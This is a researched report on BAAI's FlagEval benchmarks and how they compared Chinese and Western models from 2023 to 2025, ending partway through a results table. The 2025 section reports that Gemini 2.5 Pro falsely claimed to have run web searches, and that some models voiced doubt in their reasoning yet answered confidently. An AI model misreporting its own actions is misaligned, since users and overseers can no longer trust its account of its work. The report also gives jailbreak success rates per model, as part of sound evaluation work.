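# Lin Yonghua and FlagEval's comparisons of Chinese and foreign AI models

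## 2023: How FlagEval was built and what its first rankings measured

Lin Yonghua is vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese), a non-profit research institute that both builds and tests AI models. In June 2023 BAAI launched FlagEval (Tiancheng, or "Libra", in Chinese), a platform and toolkit for testing large models. "Large model" is the usual Chinese term for a big AI model that learns from broad data, whether text, images, video or speech. Lin and BAAI have since used FlagEval's results to describe the gap between Chinese and Western models, including in two large comparisons in 2024.

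According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, BAAI released FlagEval at that conference as part of WuDao 3.0, its new series of large models. The other parts were the Aquila text models and the Emu image model, so FlagEval came out at the same time as some of the models it would evaluate.

*Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) lists eight Chinese benchmarks that appeared between 25 April and 15 June 2023, with FlagEval seventh, on 10 June. SuperCLUE (9 May) kept both its questions and its code private. C-Eval (15 May) offered 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects for download but withheld the answers. CMMLU (15 June) published 11,528 questions in 67 subjects, answers included. Developers who wanted a FlagEval score had to register and apply for one.

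### Lin's case for testing

Ten days after the launch, Lin gave a public lecture at East China Normal University in Shanghai. The newspaper Wenhui Daily printed a version edited by Li Nian (李念, 2023) on 29 June, titled *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (roughly, "Large models lead AI's new decade: how to keep the tide from going out").

Lin said that training a model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, used 100,000 yuan of computing power a day, about $14,000 at the time. With data, staff and testing, the whole project cost about 20 million yuan. She argued that at that price a team has to notice faults while training is still running, and she named data and evaluation as the two things to focus on. She also thought that no single number could describe what such a model can do. She said AI testing had mostly checked understanding for a decade or two, but now had to cover generation,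 then knowledge and cognition, and finally something like human thought, for which she wanted help from other disciplines.

Lin compared Chinese and foreign models by how many were available. By her count, foreign developers released 39 open language models (models whose weights anyone can download) from January to May 2023, and companies could use 16 of them commercially. Chinese developers released 11, one of which had a commercial licence. Most of the models from both groups were chat models. Only five of the foreign models and two of the Chinese ones, Fudan University's MOSS and Tsinghua's CPM-Bee, were base models, which others can build on. Lin wanted more Chinese base models, partly for reasons that scores don't measure. Developers everywhere trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Little of it is in Chinese, and she said that 17% of its Chinese-language sites were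 based in China.

A count of releases and licences does not measure how good the models were. In *ChatGLM*, a slide deck from July 2023, the Tsinghua computer scientist Dong Yuxiao (东昱晓, 2023) wrote that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that Chinese research on large models was still a generation behind. Dong worked on ChatGLM, one of the leading Chinese models, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lag.

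### How the test worked

FlagEval organizes its tests along three dimensions. The first is the capability under test, such as reasoning or mathematics. The second is the task used to test it, such as picking one of four options or writing a paragraph. The third is the metric, such as the share of correct answers. Each score therefore applies to one combination of the three, and a ranking is based on some average over many combinations. In June 2023 Lin said the system had 22 test sets in Chinese and English, with more than 80,000 items. By 2025 BAAI's *FlagEval evaluation platform* page listed over 40 capabilities, five tasks and four categories of metric.

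BAAI built the toolkit to do more than rank finished models. The *FlagEval* README, the introductory file that accompanies the code, lists foundation models, the algorithms that train them, and the algorithms that fine-tune or compress them as subjects for evaluation. The scope includes images and audio as well as text. For image generators, BAAI published 1,624 English and 339 Chinese prompts, which annotators had labelled independently, with a third party settling disagreements.

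The basic division among language models is between base and chat models. A base model has had only its first training, on raw text, and it continues whatever passage it is given. A chat model is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Lin compared the first stage of training to an undergraduate education and the second to on-the-job training. The two kinds of model need different tests, because a base model given only a question may continue with another question. A ranking that mixed them would mostly reflect which models had been through the second stage.

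Testers can score a multiple-choice question by appending each option to the question and checking which combination the model rates most probable, or by having the model write its answer. BAAI chose the second method for chat models, reasoning that users interact with a chat model through what it writes. Trendshift's *AI prompts* page reproduces the README for the later Aquila2 models, in which BAAI explained the rule. A model that writes "The answer is A" gets zero if the correct reply is "A". The score therefore depends on format as well as knowledge, and a model that chooses the right option more often can still score lower if it adds extra words.

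All of that is objective evaluation, which scores answers against a fixed key. Open-ended answers need subjective evaluation, in which people or another model judge the text. Lin told her Shanghai audience that so far only people could do this properly. BAAI had tried using ChatGPT to help, but she said AI judgements were still far off in many test cases, and that it was also hard to keep human judges consistent. The last stage was red-teaming, in which staff who had not helped build the model posed as users and asked it hostile or tricky questions.

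Zeng and colleagues report that the multiple-choice part of FlagEval's Chinese tests that summer drew mainly on C-Eval, questions from the 2023 university entrance examination, and a Chinese translation of MMLU, a widely used English test of school and university subjects. In the open-ended part, people judged the answers to 190 questions. GPT-4 wrote another 550 questions, human editors refined them, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

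Both parts have a weakness when used to compare Chinese and foreign models. Lin argued in her lecture that translation cannot convey much of what a model should know about China, and the same limit applies to a translated exam. GPT-4, the strongest foreign competitor at the time, also graded more than half of the open-ended test.

C-SEM, a test of Chinese word and sentence meaning, avoids the translation problem because BAAI wrote it around the Chinese language. Version 1.0 has four sub-tests:

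- classifying the relation between words, for example whether two words are synonyms or opposites;
- classifying the relation between sentences, for example whether two of them mean the same;
- telling apart the senses of one word in different sentences. The verb 打 (*dǎ*) means "hit", but it also serves for making a phone call and playing basketball;
- naming the figure of speech in a sentence, such as a metaphor or an exaggeration.

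(The examples are illustrative and do not come from the test.) A model that learned mostly from English text could do well on translated MMLU and badly on C-SEM. The effect on its rank depends on how much weight C-SEM gets.

The weight given to each ability can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in Chinese comprehension, while model B scores 62 and 74. If both abilities count equally, A wins by 70 to 68. If comprehension counts for three quarters of the total, B wins by 71 to 65. B leads whenever mathematics counts for less than about 44%. Every overall ranking depends on a choice of weights, and a close result may reflect little more than that choice.

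### What the early results showed

BAAI published results on the FlagEval website and summarised some of them on the download pages of its own models. These summaries compare successive versions of its Aquila models. BAAI's *Update README.md* reports a slight overall gain for version 0.8 of AquilaChat-7B over version 0.7, including a gain of around 10% on the Chinese MMLU. BAAI's *Update README_zh.md* reports gains of 12.46% on C-Eval and 10.88% on MMLU for a new version. BAAI did not give the starting scores, so these gains cannot be used to compare Aquila with rival models.

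Models' positions could shift quickly, so one month's ranking was a poor guide to the next. BAAI released the larger Aquila2 models on 12 October 2023 and an improved 34-billion-parameter version on 25 October. It reported that the new base model had gained 6.9% overall on objective tests and 28% on OCNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one Chinese sentence follows from another.

The same README compares Aquila2 with Chinese and American chat models on six reasoning tests. BAAI published this comparison to present its own model, and the results do not come from the FlagEval leaderboard, but they give some idea of the gap between Chinese and American models in late 2023.

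| Chat model | Developer | Average over six reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 81.1 |
| AquilaChat2-34B | BAAI (China) | 58.3 |
| LLaMA-70B-Chat | Meta (US) | 57.2 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI (US) | 55.6 |
| InternLM-20B-Chat | Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | 53.9 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | Baichuan (China) | 53.3 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba (China) | 51.1 |

By these scores, the open Chinese models were close to ChatGPT and more than 20 points behind GPT-4. The small differences are not very reliable, because nearly every individual score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per test, or 180 in all. If so, ChatGPT led InternLM by three questions. GPT-4's lead is far too large to be explained by the small number of questions. BAAI also reported a score of 69.4 for its own model after extra fine-tuning and with prompts to reason step by step, but it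 listed no such variant for other developers' models.

Zeng and colleagues, who worked at a Chinese language-technology company, found a much narrower gap in August 2023. They put 11,000 questions to ten models, and GPT-4 came first with 41.12 points, followed by the Chinese ChatGLM-Std with 39.86. Their scoring method probably narrowed the differences between models, because outside mathematics 70% of a mark depended on how many words and characters an answer shared with a reference text. A correct answer in different words therefore lost points. GPT-4's lead was about one point on this measure and over 20 on BAAI's reasoning tests, though the two comparisons mostly covered different Chinese models.

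### BAAI's own models in the ranking

In her June lecture, Lin cited FlagEval's latest results as evidence that AquilaChat performed best while using about half as much training data as other models. Her institute had built AquilaChat, chosen the tests and set their weights.

FlagEval's ranking could favour BAAI's own model, Aquila, even if nobody cheated or set out to flatter it. Lin described evaluation as part of building a model, with a team training, testing, adjusting and testing again. BAAI lists training and fine-tuning methods among the things FlagEval is meant to evaluate. If its engineers used FlagEval in that loop, Aquila would have improved on the abilities FlagEval measures, while a competitor that applied for a single test at the end would not have had that chance.

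Outside evidence from the period is less favorable to the model. Zeng and colleagues placed AquilaChat-7B ninth of ten. That result does not refute Lin, since several of the models ahead of it were much bigger and some came out only after her lecture. But two models of about the same size, Qwen-7B-Chat and ChatGLM2-6B, also ranked above it. A user complained about the later series in *效果非常非常差* ("very, very poor results"; lucasjin, 2023). BAAI staff replied that their own subjective tests before release had not produced such results, and asked for the examples so they could reproduce them.

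BAAI offers only general assurances that bear on the conflict of interest. It is a non-profit institute, and in the FlagEval README it commits itself to "scientific, impartial, and clear" benchmarks. It also published some of its test material, including C-SEM, so outsiders can rerun that part. None of this separates the people who build BAAI's models from the people who grade them. It is sensible to discount Aquila's position in the 2023 results and give more weight to results for models in which BAAI had no stake, and to results that went against BAAI, such as GPT-4's lead in its reasoning table.

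### Leaked test questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, inflates scores because the model can recall answers it should have worked out. Lin herself said in June 2023 that many of the exam questions people used to test large models had already leaked into the training text, and that this skewed the results.

A few months later, in a note on its *AquilaChat2 34B* page, BAAI disclosed that Aquila2's training data had included the whole test set of GSM8K, 1,319 English maths word problems at primary-school level. The problems were in a mathematical dataset of over two million samples, recommended by a team that had often worked with BAAI. That team had removed duplicates and checked quality, but had not searched for GSM8K problems. The edit history of BAAI's *Aquila2-34B* page dates the same note there to 16 November 2023, five weeks after the models'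 release.

BAAI withdrew its GSM8K results. It also wrote that it had searched all two trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data for 21 other tests, including MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, but its note does not include the findings. In May 2024, based on BAAI's own admission, a contributor added both 34-billion-parameter models to a public register of contaminated models (bpHigh, 2024, *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*).

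It is hard to say how much the leak raised the score. Lin had told her audience that a model memorizes only a few per cent of text it has been trained on two or three times. A model that could solve half the problems unaided and had memorized the answers to a random 5% of them would score 52.5% instead of 50%. The effect grows with more repetitions, and training on the exact problems can help even when the model has not memorized any answers word for word. BAAI did not report how many times Aquila2 had been trained on the set.

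The disclosure counts in BAAI's favour, since few outsiders could have searched its training data. BAAI could not check the rest of the rankings in the same way. It owned Aquila2's two trillion training tokens but had no such access to the training data of GPT-4 or most Chinese competitors, any of which might have been trained on C-Eval or MMLU. *CLEVA* (2023), a rival Chinese platform that tested 23 models, tried to prevent contamination by using a large share of newly written questions and drawing a different subset for each round of its leaderboard, so that questions leaked from one round would be of little use in the next.

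## 2024: Two large comparisons of Chinese and foreign models

BAAI published two large comparisons in 2024, one in May of more than 140 models and one in December of more than 100. By July, FlagEval had completed more than 1,000 evaluations and built up a large stock of original questions that it kept private, according to the Chongqing Evening News (2024). Keeping the questions private reduces contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. The secrecy is also incomplete, because to test a closed model BAAI must send its questions to the company that runs the model.

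BAAI updated the FlagEval leaderboard in mid-June, between the two releases. The June scores are separate from the results of both releases. They cover only language models, so they don't show which image and video generators BAAI ranked first in May or December.

### GPT-4 and Doubao-Pro in June

On questions with a fixed answer key, GPT-4 came first among closed models with 76.11 points. Doubao-Pro, which ByteDance had released on 15 May, came second with 75.96. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 was third, followed by Baichuan3 and Moonshot-v1, from two Chinese start-ups. On open-ended questions, Doubao-Pro was second again, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.

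GPT-4's lead of 0.15 points over Doubao-Pro is too small to separate them. If the score were a plain percentage of correct answers, chance in the choice of questions could easily put 0.2 points between two equally good models, even on a test as long as the whole of FlagEval in 2023, which had more than 80,000 items. Doubao-Pro ranked first for mathematics and for the use of knowledge, so GPT-4 must have made up the difference on other abilities, and a slightly different weighting would have reversed the order.

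The best Chinese model was about level with GPT-4 on FlagEval's fixed-answer questions, but that doesn't mean it was level with the best American models. OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023 and sold several later versions under that name, and the newspaper did not say which one BAAI had tested. Neither GPT-4o nor Anthropic's Claude 3 was in the top five. BAAI probably left them out of this part of the test, since both were strong models and unlikely to have scored below Moonshot-v1.

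### What other testers found

Other Chinese testers put the leading American models clearly ahead that year. Tsinghua University's SuperBench compared 14 models, and the South China Morning Post reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 led in several abilities, including understanding meaning, writing code and following human instructions. The Chinese models, the best of which were ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4, did better on Chinese-language tasks, but the researchers found "obvious gaps" in coding and in acting within real-world environments. The result is more credible because Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, which gave the university some reason to hope that GLM-4 would do well.

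SuperCLUE's team reached a similar view in April, after testing 32 models. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, covers their report, in which GPT-4 Turbo had a significant lead over the best Chinese models. SuperCLUE keeps its questions private and tests in Chinese, so neither private questions nor the test language explains why the gap was so much smaller in FlagEval's June table. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Doubao-Pro came out in May, too late for SuperCLUE's report, and without it the best Chinese model in FlagEval's table would have been ERNIE 4.0.

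The University of Hong Kong business school's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* ranks ERNIE Bot 4 first overall in Chinese and gives GPT-4 Turbo a clear advantage in English. The school used the same framework for both languages, covering general language ability, academic subjects, and safety and responsibility.

The two Hong Kong tests differed in more than language. Jiang Zhenhui, Miao Xiaoyu and Li Jiaxin (2024), in *英文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* ("Evaluating large language models in English"), wrote new English questions rather than simply translating the Chinese ones. They also replaced a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which had received extra training in Chinese, with the standard 70-billion-parameter version. They expected foreign models to have an advantage in English and used them as the benchmark for the Chinese ones. The new questions may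 explain some of the change in the top rankings, but the change is in the direction one would expect given the language of most of each group's training text.

On a platform like FlagEval, which tests models in both Chinese and English, the overall ranking can depend on the share of questions in each language. Any single figure for the gap between China and the West can depend on that share too.

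### Who marks the answers, and which questions they ask

*中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* ("Evaluating large language models in Chinese"; Jiang, Li and Miao, 2024) bases its Chinese ranking on a weighted score that combines human ratings of general language ability and safety with the number of correct answers in academic subjects. ERNIE Bot 4's first place therefore partly reflects how people judged its handling of safety questions, not just how well it writes Chinese.

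HKU Business School's second Chinese ranking, *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)*, used no human markers. Instead, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo read two models' answers to the same question and picked the better one. The ranking covered 14 models, which form 91 possible pairs. The school turned the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a 200-point lead means about 76%.

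Automatic judging makes it practical to compare every pair of models many times. But a judge built by OpenAI may prefer the style of OpenAI's models and rank them higher than their ability warrants. The second ranking was also narrower, covering only free question-and-answer, content generation, scenario simulation and role-playing. A model could move between the two lists because of the judge or because of the tasks, and it's impossible to tell which from the positions alone.

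The type of question can matter even more, as two tests based on the 2024 university entrance examination show. Shanghai AI Laboratory used OpenCompass, its evaluation system, to give the exam to GPT-4o and six open models from Alibaba, 01.AI, Zhipu, the laboratory itself and the French company Mistral. Liu (2024) reported in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China's College Entrance Math Test* that all seven failed mathematics. *AI scores high in China's 'gaokao' language tests, low in math* (Asia News Network, 2024) reported averages of 81% for English, 67% for Chinese and 36% for mathematics.

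In June 2024, Fudan University's language-processing laboratory tested 13 products on that year's exam mathematics. According to the Chongqing Evening News, Doubao did best on one of the national papers, answering 74.66% of its objective questions correctly, more than GPT-4o. The Shanghai result from the same month made AI look worse at mathematics, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Fudan's is the best score among 13 products and covers only questions with a fixed answer, while Shanghai's is an average of seven models that did not include Doubao.

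A new exam avoids contamination in models trained before June, but it is less useful for comparing performance across languages. The Chinese paper tests the candidates' own language at a much higher level than the English paper, which tests a foreign one. The models scored higher in English partly because that paper was easier, so their marks don't show that these mostly Chinese models were better at English than Chinese.

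### Versions and access

Jiang, Li and Miao tested 14 models through APIs, which let programs send requests to a model, and listed the exact versions. They left out Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude because they could reach them only through a website. ERNIE Bot 4 was therefore the best in Chinese among a group that did not include two of the main American competitors. The team added Google's Gemini and Claude 2 in the English test a month later.

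A company's website and its API can also give different results for nominally the same model. The website may add search results or hidden instructions to each request, and may filter the responses. HKU Business School ran into this problem in a later test of how well models understood pictures. The notes to *Evaluation of Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts* list five Chinese products that each failed to respond to five or more prompts because of "sensitivity or unknown issues". The school tested three of them by API and two as web-connected products, and warned that the failures might have lowered their scores. It is fair to count refusals against a product that people want to use, but they don't show whether the model could have read the picture.

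The model version also matters. An OpenCompass score table lists each model with its release date and includes two versions of DeepSeek-V2.5, from September and December 2024. Eight of its tests have scores for both versions and for Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Release | Unweighted average of the eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 69.8 |
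| DeepSeek-V2.5-1210 | 10 December 2024 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | 61.6 |

Claude was ahead of the September version on seven tests and level on the eighth. It was ahead of the December version on six and behind on two. On one of those two, it probably trailed by a single question, because every score on that test is a multiple of one thirtieth. The update halved the average gap, but on another test, for which Claude has no score, DeepSeek's result fell from 74.54 to 62.78. The update barely changed the model's name, so a comparison that gives only "DeepSeek-V2.5" could refer to either version.

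### FlagEval Debate

In the third quarter of 2024, BAAI tried testing models by having two of them debate each other, which requires no answer key. It described the contest in *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), a post on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. BAAI wrote the post as an institution, and it contains no statement by Lin.

The idea came partly from a 2018 paper by OpenAI researchers. *AI Safety via Debate* proposed having two AI systems attack each other's arguments so that a human judge could supervise systems that know more than the judge does. BAAI used the format to rank models instead. In its debates, a model that argues its side of a motion well shows that it can reason and persuade, whether or not its side is right.

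BAAI was mainly reacting to Chatbot Arena, an American website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. (BAAI had a similar site, FlagEval-Arena, which Zheng, Xuan and colleagues describe in *FlagEval-Arena* as aimed at Chinese users.) BAAI complained that under the arena method, too many comparisons end without a clear winner, the two models never respond to each other, and voters reward a familiar style or layout over content.

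A simple calculation illustrates the first complaint. If users prefer one model to another by 60 to 40, it takes about 100 decisive votes to be reasonably confident that the preference is real. If six in ten votes are ties, the site has to collect about 250 votes to get 100 decisive ones. A debate should reveal differences faster, because the opponent can attack a weak argument.

In FlagEval Debate, one model argues for a motion and another argues against it, in Chinese, English, Korean or Arabic. Experienced debaters score the reasoning, depth of argument and use of language, and an audience votes separately. BAAI included the experts because it had found that relying on user preferences alone could bias the results. It did not publish a formula for combining the experts' scores with the audience's votes.

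The early experiments had some basic failures. In a debate about a Dutch man who had fathered 1,000 children through sperm donation, one model wrote the speeches for both sides. Other models agreed with their opponents when they were supposed to disagree. BAAI reduced these errors by rewriting the instructions and changing the input format, though each model still made its own kinds of mistakes. Some small open models struggled to stay coherent or on topic.

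BAAI reported that the method separated models after only a few hundred debates. In its chart, "Model_7" clearly had the most wins and "Model_3" the most losses. A few hundred debates could plausibly identify the best and worst models, but they can't reliably rank those in the middle. If 13 models shared 300 debates equally, each would take part in about 46. A model that won 30 of them would have a win rate of 65%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so it might be only slightly better than average. BAAI kept the models' names hidden until developers had finished tuning and it had enough votes and expert reviews. The experiments therefore don't show whether Chinese or American models debate better.

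Such a comparison would be difficult in any case, because BAAI let developers adjust their own model's settings, strategy and style for the contest. BAAI expected these adjustments to improve performance significantly. It listed 13 participating models by 20 November 2024.

| | BAAI tuned the model | The developer tuned the model |
|---|---|---|
| American | o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI); Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | none |
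| Chinese | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba); Yi-Lightning (01.AI); DeepSeek-V2.5 (DeepSeek) | ERNIE 4.0 Turbo (Baidu); Doubao-pro (ByteDance); Hunyuan-Turbo (Tencent); GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu AI); Step-2 (StepFun) |

Five of the eight Chinese models, but none of the American ones, had help from their developers. Any developer could apply, and BAAI may have tuned the American models with great care. But if Doubao-pro beat GPT-4o under these conditions, the result might partly reflect the work ByteDance's engineers put into the contest. BAAI's list also gives no date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in two versions that year, in June and October.

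### How companies and newspapers used the results

ByteDance gained the most visible publicity from the June leaderboard. The Chongqing Evening News called it Doubao's first appearance in a public evaluation, and opened by describing Chinese models as well placed to overtake their rivals. The article listed Doubao's best categories. A heading on the same page advertised an AI roadshow by Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, which promised stronger models and lower prices. The newspaper reported that GPT-4 was first on the objective questions, but did not comment on how small the difference was or which GPT-4 BAAI had used.

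ByteDance had already published its own scores in May. Huanqiu's *豆包大模型披露评测成绩,较上一代提升19%* (2024) ("Doubao discloses its test scores, up 19% on the previous generation") reported a total of 76.8 over 11 test sets, including MMLU and GSM8K, the set of maths problems that had leaked into Aquila2's training data. All nine models in that comparison were Chinese, whereas FlagEval's table placed Doubao next to GPT-4 and came from an institution that did not sell Doubao. The two totals, 76.8 and 75.96, are close but come from different tests.

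News outlets also chose which findings to emphasize in their headlines. In its headline on SuperBench, the South China Morning Post first named Baidu and Zhipu as the leaders among Chinese developers, then mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic. On the Shanghai exam, Yicai reported in its headline that GPT-4o and six other chatbots had failed mathematics, while Asia News Network began with the high marks in languages. Both headlines were accurate. Neither outlet's headline presented the exam as a contest between China and the United States, although it included models from both.

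## 2025 and 2026: Reasoning models, user votes and the gap today

By 2025 the leading developers in both countries were building reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. BAAI compared such models in *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025. The project page, FlagEval's *LRM-Eval*, lists Lin among 29 authors. The names are listed alphabetically by given name, so her position doesn't indicate her role in the work.

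The team wanted questions that could not have been in most of the models' training data. It collected problems from university courses taught in spring 2025, word puzzles published by the New York Times since May, and recent contest problems from the programming site LeetCode. Staff wrote other questions, including 103 about recent research papers and 39 about obscure facts, such as how many Premier League goals Sun Jihai scored. This made it less likely that the models had been trained on the same questions, but the types of task were familiar, so developers could still have trained them on similar ones.

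Reasoning models can answer the same question differently each time, because developers recommend settings that add a lot of randomness. The team therefore ran each question four times and reported the average and the spread. It also plotted accuracy against the number of tokens each model used rather than price, because token counts reflect how much reasoning an answer took and prices keep changing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next averaged about 30,000 tokens per problem, so many that the team left it off the chart for text problems.

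The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven reasoning models, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | Developer | Course problems (41) | Word puzzles (31) | Ciphers (19) | Research papers (103) | Obscure facts (39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | OpenAI (US) | 75.6 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 60.4 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
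| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 51.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic (US) | 62.8 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 89.3 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek (China) | 62.2 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 86.7 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 57.3 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 82.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba (China) | 57.3 | 50.8 | 67.1 | 87.4 | 63.5 |

GPT-5 was well ahead on the first three tests, but it was ahead of the other American models too. DeepSeek-R1 was level with Claude Sonnet 4 on course problems, and all three Chinese models beat GPT-5 on the research papers. The word puzzles depend on English wordplay, which may have lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat. Small differences mean little, because DeepSeek-R1's score on course problems had a standard deviation of 10 points across its four runs.

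The programming results show the widest gap, with GPT-5 at 74.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best Chinese model, at 35.3%, but they are also the least trustworthy. The authors noticed that some programs had the right logic but expected their input in the wrong format, and counted these as failures. GPT-5-mini scored 68% at low effort, 26% at medium and 76% at high. The model is unlikely to have lost most of its programming ability only at medium effort, so formatting probably had a large effect.

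Qin and colleagues warn that the samples are small and many of the error bars are wide. They tested only problems that a program or another model could check, and did not test models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. They revised the report after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That model solved all the course problems and 97% of the word puzzles in a single run. Some of the questions had been online for months by then, but they found the same pattern on newer ones. They decided to stop updating the text tests and were pessimistic about how much more such problems could reveal at a reasonable cost.

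### Faults in the models' reasoning

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to look for faults in the models' written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed to have searched the web in about 40% of its attempts at the questions about obscure facts, compared with 4% for Qwen3 and 1% for DeepSeek-R1. On another set of word puzzles, modelled on an American radio programme, the Chinese models more often expressed obvious doubt in their reasoning but answered confidently. GPT-4.1-mini found this mismatch in 85% of Qwen3's attempts and 80% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, compared with 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.

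These figures may make the Chinese models look worse than they were. DeepSeek and Alibaba show the full reasoning, while Google provides only a summary, which can leave out signs of doubt. The analysis does not include GPT-5.

The authors also tested the models with 120 harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A higher score means the model gave more harmful help. DeepSeek-R1 scored 30% on the harmful requests and 40% on the jailbreaks, while GPT-5 scored 4% and 0%. The authors concluded that open reasoning models may be more vulnerable, but their results suggest that a developer's safety training matters more than whether the weights are public. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had among the lowest scores, at 2% and 0%, while xAI's closed Grok 3 mini had the highest, at 50% and 76%.

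### Tests with images

The same report introduced ROME, a set of 281 questions about images. The questions cover subjects including diagrams, puzzles, memes, places and spatial relations. One meme shows √−1, 2³, Σ and π, followed by "and it was delicious!" The solver has to read the symbols aloud as "I ate some pie".

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.2% overall and GPT-5 60.3%, and long reasoning brought little improvement. ROME is weak evidence about Chinese models because it tested only three, all from Alibaba and all older than GPT-5. On the 30 questions with several images, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 33%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and half of GPT-5's score.

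Chinese models had done better in an earlier comparison by He, Liu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *FlagEvalMM*, describes BAAI's software for testing models with images and video. They compared vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, by their average rank across public and in-house tests, where a lower rank is better.

| Model | Developer | Overall | English | Chinese |
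|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google (US) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Alibaba (China) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Alibaba (China) | 6.7 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | 6.9 | 4.2 | 13.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | OpenAI (US) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

Claude ranked second of these six in English and last in Chinese. The overall figures fit an average of five English rankings and two Chinese ones, so English counted for more than twice as much as Chinese. If the two languages had counted equally, Gemini would have stayed first, but Claude would have dropped from a tie with InternVL to more than two places behind it.

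He and colleagues also compared image generators, using English prompts because some of the models accepted only English. Three people rated each image. Tencent's Hunyuan-Image came first with 73.0 points, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-Image with 71.7 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with 70.1. The result depended on using human judges, who rated the look of Hunyuan's images 10 points higher than DALL-E 3's, while an automatic measure of beauty scored DALL-E 3's 9 points higher.

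### How users voted

BAAI opened FlagEval-Arena in late September 2024 and had collected tens of thousands of valid votes by the time Zheng and colleagues described it in 2025. Users of Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, had four choices when comparing two answers: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both bad. FlagEval-Arena has six, because users can also say that an answer is much better. Ties, including "both bad", made up 36% of the votes in a sample from LM Arena and 15% on FlagEval-Arena.

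Both sites use the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength, *s*, so that the chance of A beating B is

*s*A / (*s*A + *s*B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A has three times B's strength, it should win 75% of their contests. If B also has twice C's strength, A should beat C about 86% of the time, even if no user has compared them. FlagEval-Arena counts "much better" as a full win, and "better" as three quarters of a win for one model and a quarter for the other. Ignoring this distinction made no notable difference to the ranking.

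The bigger difference is in who votes and what they ask. BAAI advertised the site on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the AI community. In a sample of about 2,000 text prompts, 68% asked for information, 13% asked for help with writing, 8% concerned programming and under 2% were maths problems. The strongest models all handle most of these requests well, so their scores were close.

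The order also differed from LM Arena's general ranking. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, were not among the best on BAAI's site. They were also not among the best in LM Arena's ranking for Chinese prompts, so their lower position on BAAI's site is probably due more to the language than to the platform.

Zheng and colleagues also adjusted the scores for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. Some models that gave wordy or heavily formatted answers then fell from the top, and the language models' scores moved even closer together. Well-formatted answers also tended to be more thorough, so this does not prove that users were voting for the layout.

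Reasoning models did poorly in the arena at first because users strongly preferred models that answered quickly. BAAI added a separate mode for people willing to wait, in which the reasoning stays hidden until they have voted. A model can therefore do well on the hard problems in the *FlagEval Findings Report* and badly in the ordinary arena just because it takes too long to answer.

### The Hong Kong reasoning tests

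The University of Hong Kong's business school ran its own reasoning tests in 2025. In *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared 37 Chinese and American models released up to September of that year. One test used questions that required both pictures and text to answer, and 29 graduate students marked the responses. The other used mathematical olympiad problems, and three members of olympiad training teams marked the solutions for correctness, logic and originality.

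| Model | Pictures and text | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 91 | 48 |
| GPT-5 (automatic) | 85 | 22 |
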